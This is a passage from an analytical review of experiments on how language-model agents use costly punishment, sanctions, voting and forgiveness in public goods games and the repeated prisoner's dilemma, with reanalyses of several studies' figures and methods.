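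A positive slope also doesn't prove that agents were targeting generous members. If a regression pools many groups, and the groups that contribute more also fine each other more, the slope will be positive even when fines within each group are random. Teo doesn't say whether the regression accounts for these differences between groups.

The 1.5B and 14B models had the strongest bias against generous members in the first round, before anyone could have been punished, so revenge can't explain it. Envy can't either, because generous members earn the least. Teo suggests that the models reflexively target the most conspicuous contributor. A simpler possibility is that small models tend to write a large number next to a member who contributed a large number.

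The punishment prompt makes confusion more likely. As printed in Teo, it lists the agent's own contribution, what the other three put in the pot, and the cost of punishing, but it doesn't explain what the pot is for or that contributions benefit everyone. A person would probably guess this, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model might not, and without that information it has no reason to regard a contribution of 8 as worse than one of 14.

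*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* did explain the game, but its agents still chose their targets poorly. Members who had contributed at least their group's average received 52% of all punishment. Random punishment would produce about the same figure if half the members were at or above the average, as in the worked round. Antisocial punishment is defined by comparing the target with the punisher, so the 52% doesn't exactly measure it. In a group averaging 11, an agent that gave 20 could punish one that gave 12, and the fine would count towards the 52% without being antisocial. Still, the agents targeted low contributors far less consistently than the people Fehr and Gächter studied.

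Language models can find the right targets when they are told whom to punish. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), a preliminary study, assigned each agent a strategy, and agents with a punishing strategy reliably identified and punished both defectors and members who had failed to punish. When a fine took 6 from its target and 1 from the punisher, punishment kept defection from spreading. When the prompt left these amounts unspecified, defectors took over by the second generation, apparently because the model chose fines that were too small. Poor targeting in the other experiments may therefore come more from the lack of any rule about whom to punish than from an inability to recognise free riders.

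Some agents in the mixed groups did apply such a rule. Madmoun and Lahlou quote a DeepSeek-V3 agent that punished a player for giving 10 tokens when the others had given 12 to 15. The agent called the fine a worthwhile investment and cited lessons from an earlier game. Claude Opus 4.1 had written those lessons and the researchers had put them in the prompt, so the agent was partly following advice. A Qwen2.5 agent in the same condition noticed that a member had given 10 when the average was 13, but decided that spending 10 tokens to remove 30 was not worth it.

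### Whether punished agents strike back

Herrmann and colleagues found that human antisocial punishment seems to be partly revenge. To look for revenge in models, Teo measures a retaliation correlation between the punishment an agent receives in one round and the punishment it gives in the next. The correlation would be close to 1 if the most heavily punished agents consistently became the heaviest punishers, and 0 if the two were unrelated. Across the six sizes, it ranged from −0.13 to 0.12.

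Teo takes this as a sign that the models don't retaliate, but the published punishment prompt covers only the current round. It contains no history and no information about whether an agent has been punished, so an agent that saw only this text could not have retaliated for a fine. In that case, one would expect a correlation near zero even if the models were inclined to retaliate.

Teo's program also recorded zero punishment whenever it couldn't find a number in a reply. Teo acknowledges that this makes the total punishment a lower bound, but argues that it has little effect on the slope and the correlation. If the unreadable replies occurred at random, though, the false zeros would pull both towards zero, which could also hide some retaliation.

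The agents in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment saw past contributions and punishments, so they could have retaliated. The paper doesn't measure how often they did, but some agents mentioned retaliation in their written explanations. A Mixtral agent decided not to punish in the first round because punishment might "initiate a cycle of retaliation". A Qwen2.5 agent contributed nothing in the last round, noting that it had been heavily punished despite giving about as much as everyone else. Keeping its tokens lowered the others' payoffs and raised its own, so this could be retaliation without any cost. But its main stated reason was that no rounds remained, and final-round defection was common in all conditions.

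Punishment also did not make its targets more generous in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, where agents who had just been punished contributed no more in the next round than those who had not. The punished agents could still have improved if they had started from much lower contributions, but the two groups probably started fairly close together, since about half the punishment went to members who contributed the average or more. When generous and stingy members are both fined, an agent can learn very little from a fine about whether it should give more.

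### Larger models

The experiments that compare the same game with and without punishment cover only small open-weight models. Bin Tareaf ran every SILICA model on one consumer graphics card and states that the results do not establish how frontier models behave. Teo's models are all from 2024 and belong to one family, in which size affected behavior relevant to punishment. In a separate test, Teo told agents the others' expected average contribution and asked for their own. For each extra token from the others, the 1.5B model added between 0.12 and 0.23 tokens and the 32B model between 0.47 and 0.70, which is close to the human range. Only the 32B model directed more punishment at low contributors throughout the game. Punishment still did not increase its cooperation, but the smaller models' errors are a poor guide to how a much larger model would behave.

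Madmoun and Lahlou tested three OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, in a version of the game that multiplied the pot by 4 instead of 1.6. They report full cooperation with messages and none without. But at that multiplier, every contributed token returns a whole token to the agent who gave it, so free riding gains nothing and the game is no longer a dilemma. The payoffs are also hard to interpret, because full contribution for ten rounds should earn each agent 800 tokens, but the reported figure is 480. If the game lasted ten rounds, fines must have destroyed 320 tokens per agent in groups that were cooperating perfectly, which seems unlikely. These results provide little evidence about how the larger models punish or respond to punishment by peers.

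## Groups that can choose, vote for or inherit sanctions

In the public goods experiments above, researchers decided whether agents could punish each other. Other experiments leave part of that decision to the models, which can join a group with sanctions, vote on rules, or inherit the strategies of earlier agents.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 2006 experiment on human participants. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joins either a group that allows sanctions or one that doesn't, receives 20 tokens, and decides how many to put into its group's pot. The program multiplies each pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among the group's members.

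Each agent then has another 20 tokens. Members of the group with sanctions can spend them on rewards, which cost 1 token and give the recipient 1, or on punishments, which cost 1 and remove 3. Members of the other group simply keep them. Rewards only move tokens around, while each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. If agents contribute $\bar g$ tokens on average and spend $\bar p$ on punishment, their average payoff per round is

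$$\bar\pi = 40 + 0.6\,\bar g - 4\,\bar p.$$

This comes to 40 tokens if nobody contributes or punishes, and 52 if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes. The formula gives a rough estimate of how much agents spent on punishment, since the published results include average contributions and payoffs. The published ratio of punishments to rewards then gives an estimate of how much they spent on rewards, assuming it is a ratio of tokens. All amounts in the table are tokens per agent per round.

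| Model | Contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Spent on rewards (estimate) | Spent on punishment (estimate) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 8 or more | under 0.1 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | over 99% | 18 | 1.1 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 14 | 0.7 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 4 | 1.9 | 41.4 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 2 | 0.5 | 43.7 |
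| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 6 | 0.5 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 2 | 1.3 | 41.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 1 | 0.9 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 3 | 2.6 | 37.0 |

The first four are models from 2024 that answer without extended reasoning. The others are OpenAI reasoning models from 2024 and 2025.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found four patterns over time. The four models without extended reasoning cooperated more as the game went on. Contributions from o1-mini fell towards zero as its agents left the group with sanctions. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperation and defection. These swings may not be typical, because each of the two played only one game, while every other model played five.

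People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more than it punished. Llama's agents gave roughly 17 tokens in rewards for each token they spent on punishment, but punishment still cost the average agent about 4.4 tokens per round, more than a third of the 11.2 tokens it gained from cooperation.

Rewards may have helped sustain Llama's cooperation. In a group of seven, an agent that contributes all 20 tokens gets 4.6 of them back from the pot, so contributing costs it 15.4. Llama's agents received about 18 tokens in rewards per round, more than that cost. But the rewards would encourage contributions only if agents who gave little received much smaller ones.

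### Did reasoning cause free riding?

The paper's title says that reasoning models become free riders, which is a fair description of o1-mini and o1-preview but not of o3-mini. o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time, and o1-preview did so 51% of the time. o3-mini contributed less than the models without extended reasoning, but it wasn't free riding in the usual sense, since it gave 5 tokens or fewer only 7% of the time at low effort and never at medium effort.

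The reasoning models all come from OpenAI and differ from the other models in more than reasoning. The three reasoning-effort settings of o3-mini are a better comparison because they change only how much the model reasons. As effort rose from low to high, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. Estimated spending on punishment also rose, from 0.5 to 2.6 tokens, whereas reasoning usually reduced punishment in one-shot games. At high effort, the agents ended up with less than the 40 tokens they would have had by neither contributing nor punishing. That result comes from a single game, but the five games at medium effort showed the same tendency.

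The estimates also suggest that reasoning models punished about as much as the others overall, but they gave far fewer rewards.

### Strategies inherited from earlier agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tests whether agents learn to use sanctions over several generations. Twelve copies of one model start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in pairs. One agent in each pair can give up any amount, and the other receives double. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can't expect the recipient to return the favour.

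The donor learns what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what the agent it gave to had given the round before, and so on for up to three steps. After each generation, the six richest agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The process continues for ten generations.

In a second version, donors can also spend $x$ units to remove $2x$ from the recipient. This is third-party punishment, because the recipient has had no chance to wrong the donor. Vallinder and Hughes ran each version five times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all from 2024.

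| Model | Encounters with punishment | Average resources after adding punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | changed little |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | fell substantially |

Claude's agents punished in only 0.06% of the roughly 7,200 encounters across the five runs, or about four times. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use costly punishment to achieve higher scores, but so few punishments can hardly have disciplined many free riders.

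The threat of punishment may have mattered more, because agents read a warning in the prompt that others might punish them. Claude's results also depended heavily on how generous the first generation was. Without punishment, the three runs in which cooperation grew began with average donations of 50% to 54%, while the two that failed began with 44% and 47%. If the warning made the first agents slightly more generous, it could have had a large effect later. Chance could also have had a large effect, because there were only five runs per version.

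Claude's agents could also sanction stingy recipients at no cost by giving them less. For example, one strategy from the tenth generation cut donations to anyone who had given away less than 24%.

Gemini's agents paid to punish in about one in seven encounters. Each unit they spent destroyed three units in total, plus whatever those units would have produced if donated later. Only the richest half survived, so the agents may have punished to weaken rivals. That would usually be a poor strategy, because punishing improves an agent's position against one rival but worsens it against the other ten.

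### Administrative penalties and peer punishment

Agents can also decide on sanctions by writing rules. In *Internal vs. External*, six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, played a public goods game, a trading game and a game about gathering resources on a grid. In some groups, each agent could propose up to two rule changes every ten turns, and the group adopted those that won a majority. Other groups had to follow fixed rules from a separate, earlier search, which used a language model to write and revise sets of rules and kept those that scored well in simulated games.

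The voting groups adopted penalties in 29 of their 30 runs, but never costly peer punishment. One public goods group required members to contribute at least 1% of their wealth per round and automatically deducted any shortfall. This is an administrative penalty, because an authority imposes it and no player has to pay for it. With peer punishment, each player may leave the expense to others, and then nobody punishes.

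The program added the text of each rule to the agents' prompts but never deducted the administrative penalties, so agents could ignore the rules without consequence.

*Internal vs. External* attributes the lack of peer punishment to a self-governing group's reluctance to impose sanctions on its own members. That explanation doesn't fit the 29 runs with penalties. The agents seem to have been willing to approve sanctions but expected someone else to carry them out.

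The 30 runs also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because agents could pay to punish in only ten of them. The trading game had no punishment action, and the grid game offered only attacks and theft. Even in those ten runs, the prompt for proposing rules did not mention paying to punish, although the agents had seen the option during play, but the prompt for the search listed both the option and its price.

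The search produced three rules for the public goods game. Agents had to contribute all 10 of their tokens each round, announce that they would do so, and spend one token to punish anyone who had contributed less in the previous round. Each agent could spend at most one token per round on punishment, which removed three tokens from the target.

If everyone followed the punishment rule, a lone free rider would always lose more than it gained. With six players and a multiplier of 1.5, a player gains 7.5 tokens by keeping all 10, but the five punishers then remove 15. The program eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, so only three were left for the last ten. With three players, a free rider gains 5 tokens and the two punishers remove 6.

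### Whether the evolved rules did better

The evolved rules clearly did better than the voted ones in the grid game and the public goods game, but made no significant difference in trading. In the public goods game, the evolved rules' success depended on the multiplier. The table converts the published productivity scores into average final wealth per agent, counting eliminated agents at the wealth they had reached. Agents who never contributed or punished would average 300 tokens at every multiplier.

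| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 284 | 338 | 444 |
| 1.0 | 261 | 292 | 300 |
| 0.75 | 251 | 263 | 226 |

With a contribution multiplier of 1.5, the evolved rules brought agents close to the maximum of 450 tokens. With a multiplier of 0.75, every contributed token lost a quarter of its value, but the rules still required agents to contribute everything. The voting groups could see that contributing was wasteful and did better.

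The results at a multiplier of 1.0 also show that some agents punished each other. Contributions at that multiplier only move tokens between players, so average wealth should be 300 however much anyone gives. In groups without rules, the average was 39 tokens lower, a total loss of about 230 per group. Only punishment destroys tokens in this game, so these groups must have spent about 58 tokens per run on it, compared with about 11 in the voting groups and almost none under the evolved rules.

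This conflicts with the paper's conflict score, which should measure spending on punishment but is listed as zero for every public goods run. The zeros are probably a reporting error, because the overall scores of the groups without rules are slightly lower than they would be with no conflict, by about as much as this amount of punishment would lower them.

GPT-OSS-120B thus punished individual players but never made punishment a rule. Its groups also punished less when they had rules of their own, even though nothing enforced them.

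*Internal vs. External* credits the punishment rule with much of the evolved rules' advantage, though agents almost never used it. The rule may have worked as a threat, but another rule already told agents to contribute everything, and they may have followed that instruction without needing a threat. Running the evolved rules without the punishment rule would separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include that version.

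### Voting with real punishment

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) combines voting with punishment that agents can carry out. The agents fish from a shared lake, where each catch depends on the agent's effort and the remaining stock. They need a minimum amount of fish each round to survive. After fishing, an agent can pay to punish another whose behaviour it disapproves of. The group then votes on a norm, written in ordinary language, for the next round. A run ends when the stock collapses, an agent starves or 50 rounds have passed.

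Gupta and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, telling agents to start with altruistic or selfish attitudes. When the fish stock grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1's groups often survived for nearly all 50 rounds, significantly longer than those of any other model. Groups of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o agents lasted about 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so these results weaken the idea that reasoning generally undermines cooperation.

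Voting seems to have helped some models. In further tests of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, groups that voted but couldn't see how well their peers were doing survived for 27 rounds on average, compared with 16 for groups that could do neither. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted only 17 rounds, while the other two models' groups averaged 32.

It is unknown how much punishment contributed to cooperation among the language models. Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off partway through some simulations, and cooperation then collapsed faster, but those simulations used simple rule-based agents. In the simulations with language models, the agents could always punish. The study therefore doesn't support its claim that punishment can produce cooperation among language models, though the claim may be true.

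### Binding agreements

Repeated play, reputation and contracts can also support cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such mechanisms in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash, all from 2025, and GPT-4o from 2024. Different models played against each other, each prompted to maximise its own points.

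On the scale in the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs gradually became more common.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, detailed | new partners, with their history and that of their past partners | 23% | not calculated |
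| Reputation, simple | new partners, with only their own history | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | the same partner every round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | a program that plays for anyone who hands over the decision | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | agreed payments between players that depend on their choices | 80% | 100% |

Contracts are the closest to an administrative penalty, except that here the program enforced them. In the public goods game, a player loses half a point by contributing, whatever the other two do. If a contract makes each non-contributor give the others more than half a point, contributing is the better choice. Unlike costly punishment, this penalty doesn't reduce the group's total, because the points go to other players.

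The extra detail about past partners lowered payoffs in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, although it ought to help, because it can show whether someone refused to cooperate out of selfishness or to punish a defector. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, by contrast, Claude's cooperation grew less when donors could see only one step back than when they could see further. The games and models differ, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

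CoopEval did not test costly punishment, so any comparison with it is limited. On the same scale, the groups in *Corrupted by Reasoning* earned between −25% (o3-mini at high effort) and 67% (GPT-4o). Contracts and mediation in CoopEval did better on average, but the groups in *Corrupted by Reasoning* played a different game, and their models were mostly older and played only with copies of themselves. It is also unclear how much these groups would have earned if none had allowed sanctions.

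### When models adopt sanctions, and what avoiding them costs

Models seem to accept sanctions most readily when they don't have to pay to enforce them. In CoopEval, agents proposed contracts and mediators and then voted on them. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Those agents agreed to payments that could count against them, much as the voting groups in *Internal vs. External* approved penalties for their own members.

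Paying to punish was less popular, though agents often joined groups that allowed it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave for their decisions. Agents in the increasingly cooperative groups cited control over the game 38 percentage points more often than o1-mini agents, who cited a wish to keep things simple 27 points more often. These explanations may not reflect what caused the choices, and some of those GPT-4o classified were its own.

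Models that spent more time outside the group with sanctions did not always contribute less. GPT-4o-mini was outside it 41% of the time but contributed slightly more than GPT-4o, which almost never left. o1-mini may therefore have contributed little for the same reason that it avoided sanctions, such as a focus on its own payoff.

Groups often saved tokens by not punishing their own members. GPT-4o contributed less than the other three models without extended reasoning, but it earned the most because it rarely punished. Llama's agents contributed 5 tokens more per round but earned less. They could have earned about 51 tokens each without punishment if their contributions had stayed as high.

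That condition is hard to check, because a credible threat can raise contributions even if no one carries it out. Of these researchers, only Vallinder and Hughes compared language models with and without the option to punish. Claude gained from having the option even though it almost never used it. This is consistent with an effective threat, but five runs are too few to rule out luck.

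## Retaliation and forgiveness in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, retaliating usually means defecting, which also raises the retaliator's payoff in that round. Whether it raises their total payoff over the game depends on how the other player reacts.

### One defection in ten rounds

This example uses the earlier payoffs of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Suppose the opponent defects in round 3 of a ten-round game and cooperates in every other round, whatever the player does. A player who starts by cooperating but never forgives a defection will defect in rounds 4 to 10. She earns 3 + 3 + 0 + 7 × 5 = 41 points and the opponent earns 11. A player who forgives at once cooperates throughout and earns 27, while the opponent earns 32.

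When the player holds the grudge, it earns 14 more points and the opponent earns 21 fewer, so their combined score falls by 7. In each round of the grudge, the player earns 2 more points and the opponent earns 3 fewer, a combined loss of 1.

This works only because the opponent does not retaliate. The table includes a second opponent that also defects unprovoked in round 3 but otherwise copies the player's previous move.

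| Player's response to the defection | Opponent who keeps cooperating (player / opponent) | Opponent who copies the player (player / opponent) |
|---|---|---|
| Never forgives | 41 / 11 | 17 / 17 |
| Copies the opponent's last move | 29 / 29 | 26 / 26 |
| Forgives at once | 27 / 32 | 27 / 32 |

Refusing to forgive earns the most against the first opponent and the least against the second. A model that refuses to forgive may therefore be exploiting a docile opponent, and a model that forgives may just be prudent. A player who cared only about points and knew that the first opponent would never retaliate would defect in all ten rounds, without waiting for the opponent to defect first, and earn 46 points.

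### Four probabilities of cooperating

Researchers often describe a player by the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The player's own move is written first, so $P(C \mid CD)$ is the probability of cooperating after having cooperated while the opponent defected. The table gives these probabilities for some well-known programmed strategies.

| Strategy | After mutual cooperation (CC) | After being exploited (CD) | After exploiting the opponent (DC) | After mutual defection (DD) |
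|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat (copies the last move) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit for tat | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Grim trigger (never forgives) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The retaliation rate is $1 - P(C \mid CD)$, the share of cases in which a player defects right after being exploited. It is 100% for both tit for tat and grim trigger, although tit for tat forgives quickly and grim trigger never does. They differ in $P(C \mid DC)$. In the example above, both strategies retaliate in round 4, when the opponent has gone back to cooperating. Tit for tat then cooperates in round 5, while grim trigger keeps defecting.

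Some studies instead report a single forgiveness rate, the share of the opponent's defections after which the player cooperates in the next round. Both Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, and Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, define it this way. The rate combines two of the four probabilities:

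$$F = w\,P(C \mid CD) + (1-w)\,P(C \mid DD).$$

Here $w$ is the share of the opponent's defections that happened while the player was cooperating. A player who cooperates 47% of the time after being exploited and 16% of the time after mutual defection could have a forgiveness rate anywhere between those figures, depending on $w$. She would spend more rounds in mutual defection against hostile opponents and so appear less forgiving, even if she responded to each outcome as before.

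### Holding a grudge

The best-known result on forgiveness comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025). They tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten-round games, with the neutral letters F and J in place of "defect" and "cooperate". When a scripted opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again.

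GPT-4 remained unforgiving when Akata and colleagues changed the order of the options, replaced the letters with other letters or numbers, and expressed the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. This was not because it misunderstood the opponent. When the prompt stated that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points.

Self-interest could explain all of this, because the players knew how many rounds there were and the scripted opponent never retaliated. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that constant defection is the equilibrium of such a game. But self-interest is a harder explanation to apply to another variation, in which GPT-4 began cooperating again in round 3 after the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. An opponent who defects by accident is just as profitable to exploit as one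 who defects on purpose, so a purely selfish player should have ignored that sentence. People also forgive more readily when they know that a defection may have been accidental. GPT-4 may have picked up this norm from human writing, or it may have taken the sentence as a hint to be lenient.

Akata and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which can make a slight preference for defecting look like an absolute refusal to forgive.

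Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, used much longer games and opponents that defected at random. Meta's Llama 2 70B (2023) and Llama 3 70B (2024) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) each played 100 games of 100 rounds against every opponent. The opponents cooperated with a fixed probability $\alpha$, from 0 to 1. Fontana and colleagues scored the models on several traits, including these:

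- A *nice* player is not the first to defect.
- A *retaliatory* player defects immediately after an unprovoked defection.
- A *forgiving* player cooperates again after the opponent has defected.
- A *troublemaking* player defects after the opponent has cooperated.

No model was nice, retaliatory and forgiving at once against any opponent, although tit for tat is all three. When opponents defected often, the models retaliated and rarely forgave. As opponents became more cooperative, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave more but stopped retaliating.

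Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds against every opponent that ever defected, but in nearly all rounds against one that never did. Fontana and colleagues call this exploitative. A grudge explains it better, because an exploiter would have taken advantage of the opponent that always cooperated. A grim-trigger player cooperates until the first defection, so its expected share of cooperative rounds in a game of $n$ rounds is

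$$\frac{1-\alpha^n}{n(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $n = 100$, this is about 10% against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, and 100% against one that always cooperates. Fontana and colleagues also matched Llama 3 to grim trigger in their own statistical comparison with known strategies. The model's high troublemaking score is consistent with this, since a grim trigger player keeps defecting after the opponent resumes cooperating, and each of those defections counts as unprovoked under the definition.

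Random opponents are a poor test of forgiveness in one respect, because their moves don't depend on the model's. Neither retaliation nor forgiveness can make them cooperate more. Defecting always earns more, so every act of forgiveness loses points. Random opponents also make it easy for the model to appear nice. One that cooperates 20% of the time will defect in the first round of 80% of games, which leaves the model little chance to defect first. GPT-3.5's niceness score against an opponent that never defected is more informative, and it was only a little above 0.5.

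A model can also appear forgiving because it fails to use the game history in its prompt. Given the full history of a game against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 began by defecting but drifted back to complete cooperation after about 50 rounds. It kept defecting when Fontana and colleagues showed it only the last ten rounds, so they used that shorter history in the main experiment.

### Profiles in a tournament

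In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested models against opponents that do respond. Their main tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten programmed strategies and two language models. Every player met every other, for a total of 276 matches. Strategies that scored above average then gained copies and others lost them, over five phases. The prompt stated the fixed probability that a match would end after each round, and no match lasted more than 30 rounds. The prompt also instructed models to maximise their total score and briefly explain each move.

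The stated probability matters because it determines whether the threat of retaliation is worth heeding. Let $p$ be the chance that the match ends after each round, and ignore the 30-round limit. Against a grim-trigger opponent, constant cooperation earns $3/p$ on average. Constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one, for an average total of $5 + (1-p)/p$. Cooperation is at least as good if

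$$\frac{3}{p} \ge 5 + \frac{1-p}{p}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p \le 0.5.$$

Payne and Alloui-Cros set the chance of the game ending after each round at 10%, 25% or 75%. The threat of permanent retaliation should therefore keep a selfish player cooperative at 10% and 25%, but not at 75%.

The table shows how often the newer models cooperated after each outcome. "Mutation" means the researchers put a random player back into the tournament in every phase. In the last tournament, three language models played against one another, a random player and a program that estimates its opponent's strategy.

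| Model and year | Tournament | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 10% | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10%, mutation | 99.3% | 23.4% | 45.1% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 10% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
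| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10%, mutation | 99.1% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10%, three language models | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 10%, three language models | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10%, three language models | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |

All three models almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation, so their defections after being exploited were responses to the opponent's move. Google's Gemini retaliated in at least 89% of cases in these tournaments. Anthropic's Claude retaliated in only 37% and was the most likely to cooperate again after every kind of defection.

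The OpenAI model, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as forgiving, is forgiving only in comparison with Gemini. In the first tournament, GPT-4o mini forgave an exploiter 15.5% of the time, not much more than the 10% programmed into generous tit for tat. After defecting on a cooperator, it returned to cooperation only a third of the time, whereas tit for tat always does.

The profiles also depended on the opponents. GPT-4o mini's rate of forgiveness after being exploited rose from 15.5% to 47.3% when it played mainly other language models, although the chance of the match ending was the same. The four probabilities take account of only the previous round, so a model that forgives one defection but not a tenth would have a different average against each set of opponents, even if its strategy stayed the same.

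When the chance of ending rose to 75%, Gemini's cooperation rate fell to 2.2%, as the calculation above predicts for a selfish player. Gemini took over 16 of the 24 places, and GPT-4o mini disappeared. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that GPT-4o mini collapsed into unconditional cooperation, because it cooperated in 95.7% of its moves. However, most of those matches lasted one round, so that figure mainly reflects opening moves. GPT-4o mini retaliated five times after being exploited, and its published probability of cooperating after being exploited, 0.167, implies that it was in that position only six times. It retaliated about as reliably as before but had few opportunities to do so.

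It is unclear whether forgiveness helped the models that practised it. In the tournament with three language models, each of the five types started with four places. Claude finished with five, GPT-4o mini with three, and Gemini and the estimating program with six each. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran every tournament once, so a few unusual matches could have caused these small differences.

Singh and colleagues also report that language models resemble the best programmed strategies in being nice, easily provoked and generous. They tested the models against 240 programmed strategies, but their evidence for this resemblance is weak because they don't name the models in the main text, and their table of forgiveness and retaliation rates covers only the programmed strategies. They also compared how quickly the models and ten people adapted when an opponent changed strategy partway through a game.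 The introduction says the models adapted more slowly than people, but in the results the best model took 3.7 rounds and people took 5.4.

The payoffs look wrong as well. The model cooperated in 66.8% of its moves after the change and earned 4.01 points. Under the stated rules, a player with that cooperation rate can average at most 0.668 × 3 + 0.332 × 5 = 3.66 points per round. The reported cooperation rate and payoff can both be right only if they cover different rounds or the payoff is in different units from those in the rules.

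### Developers and model generations

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Google's models as typically ruthless and OpenAI's as typically trusting. Affonso's much larger comparison gives little reason to expect such labels to last. It covers 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the players know the number of rounds. The models played against one another and against fixed scripts such as tit for tat.

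Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano (2025) to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% in Gemini 3. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, and from 15.1% in GPT-4.1 Nano to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. Google's recent small models were far more cooperative than OpenAI's, the opposite of the contrast in the tournaments. Size seems to matter too, since OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 (2026) cooperated 48.4% of the time.

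Affonso finds that the developer is the best predictor of cooperation, but it predicts well only for Anthropic. Anthropic's four leading models cooperated 69.0% to 71.5% of the time, though its two smaller Haiku models cooperated only 39% to 40% of the time. Cooperation rates differ by about 50 percentage points among Google's models, and by about as much among OpenAI's. Defection nearly doubled between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Mini, from about 50% to 94%. Affonso mistakenly warns that a company replacing the first with the second would get a model that defects 33 times as often, because the factor of 33 describes the fall in cooperation between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano.

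Two of the models appear in both studies, and both cooperated much less in Affonso's games. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88% of moves in Payne and Alloui-Cros's 10% tournament and 50% in Affonso's games. The corresponding rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 85% and 28.5%. A known last round may explain part of the gap, because it gives a selfish player less reason to cooperate, but the opponents and prompts also differed.

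### The last round

A player who defects in the final round can't face retaliation, because no rounds remain. A player who has cooperated only for fear of retaliation should therefore defect, while one who cooperates for other reasons may continue. In human experiments that Affonso cites, the cooperation rate in the last round usually settles between 10% and 20%.

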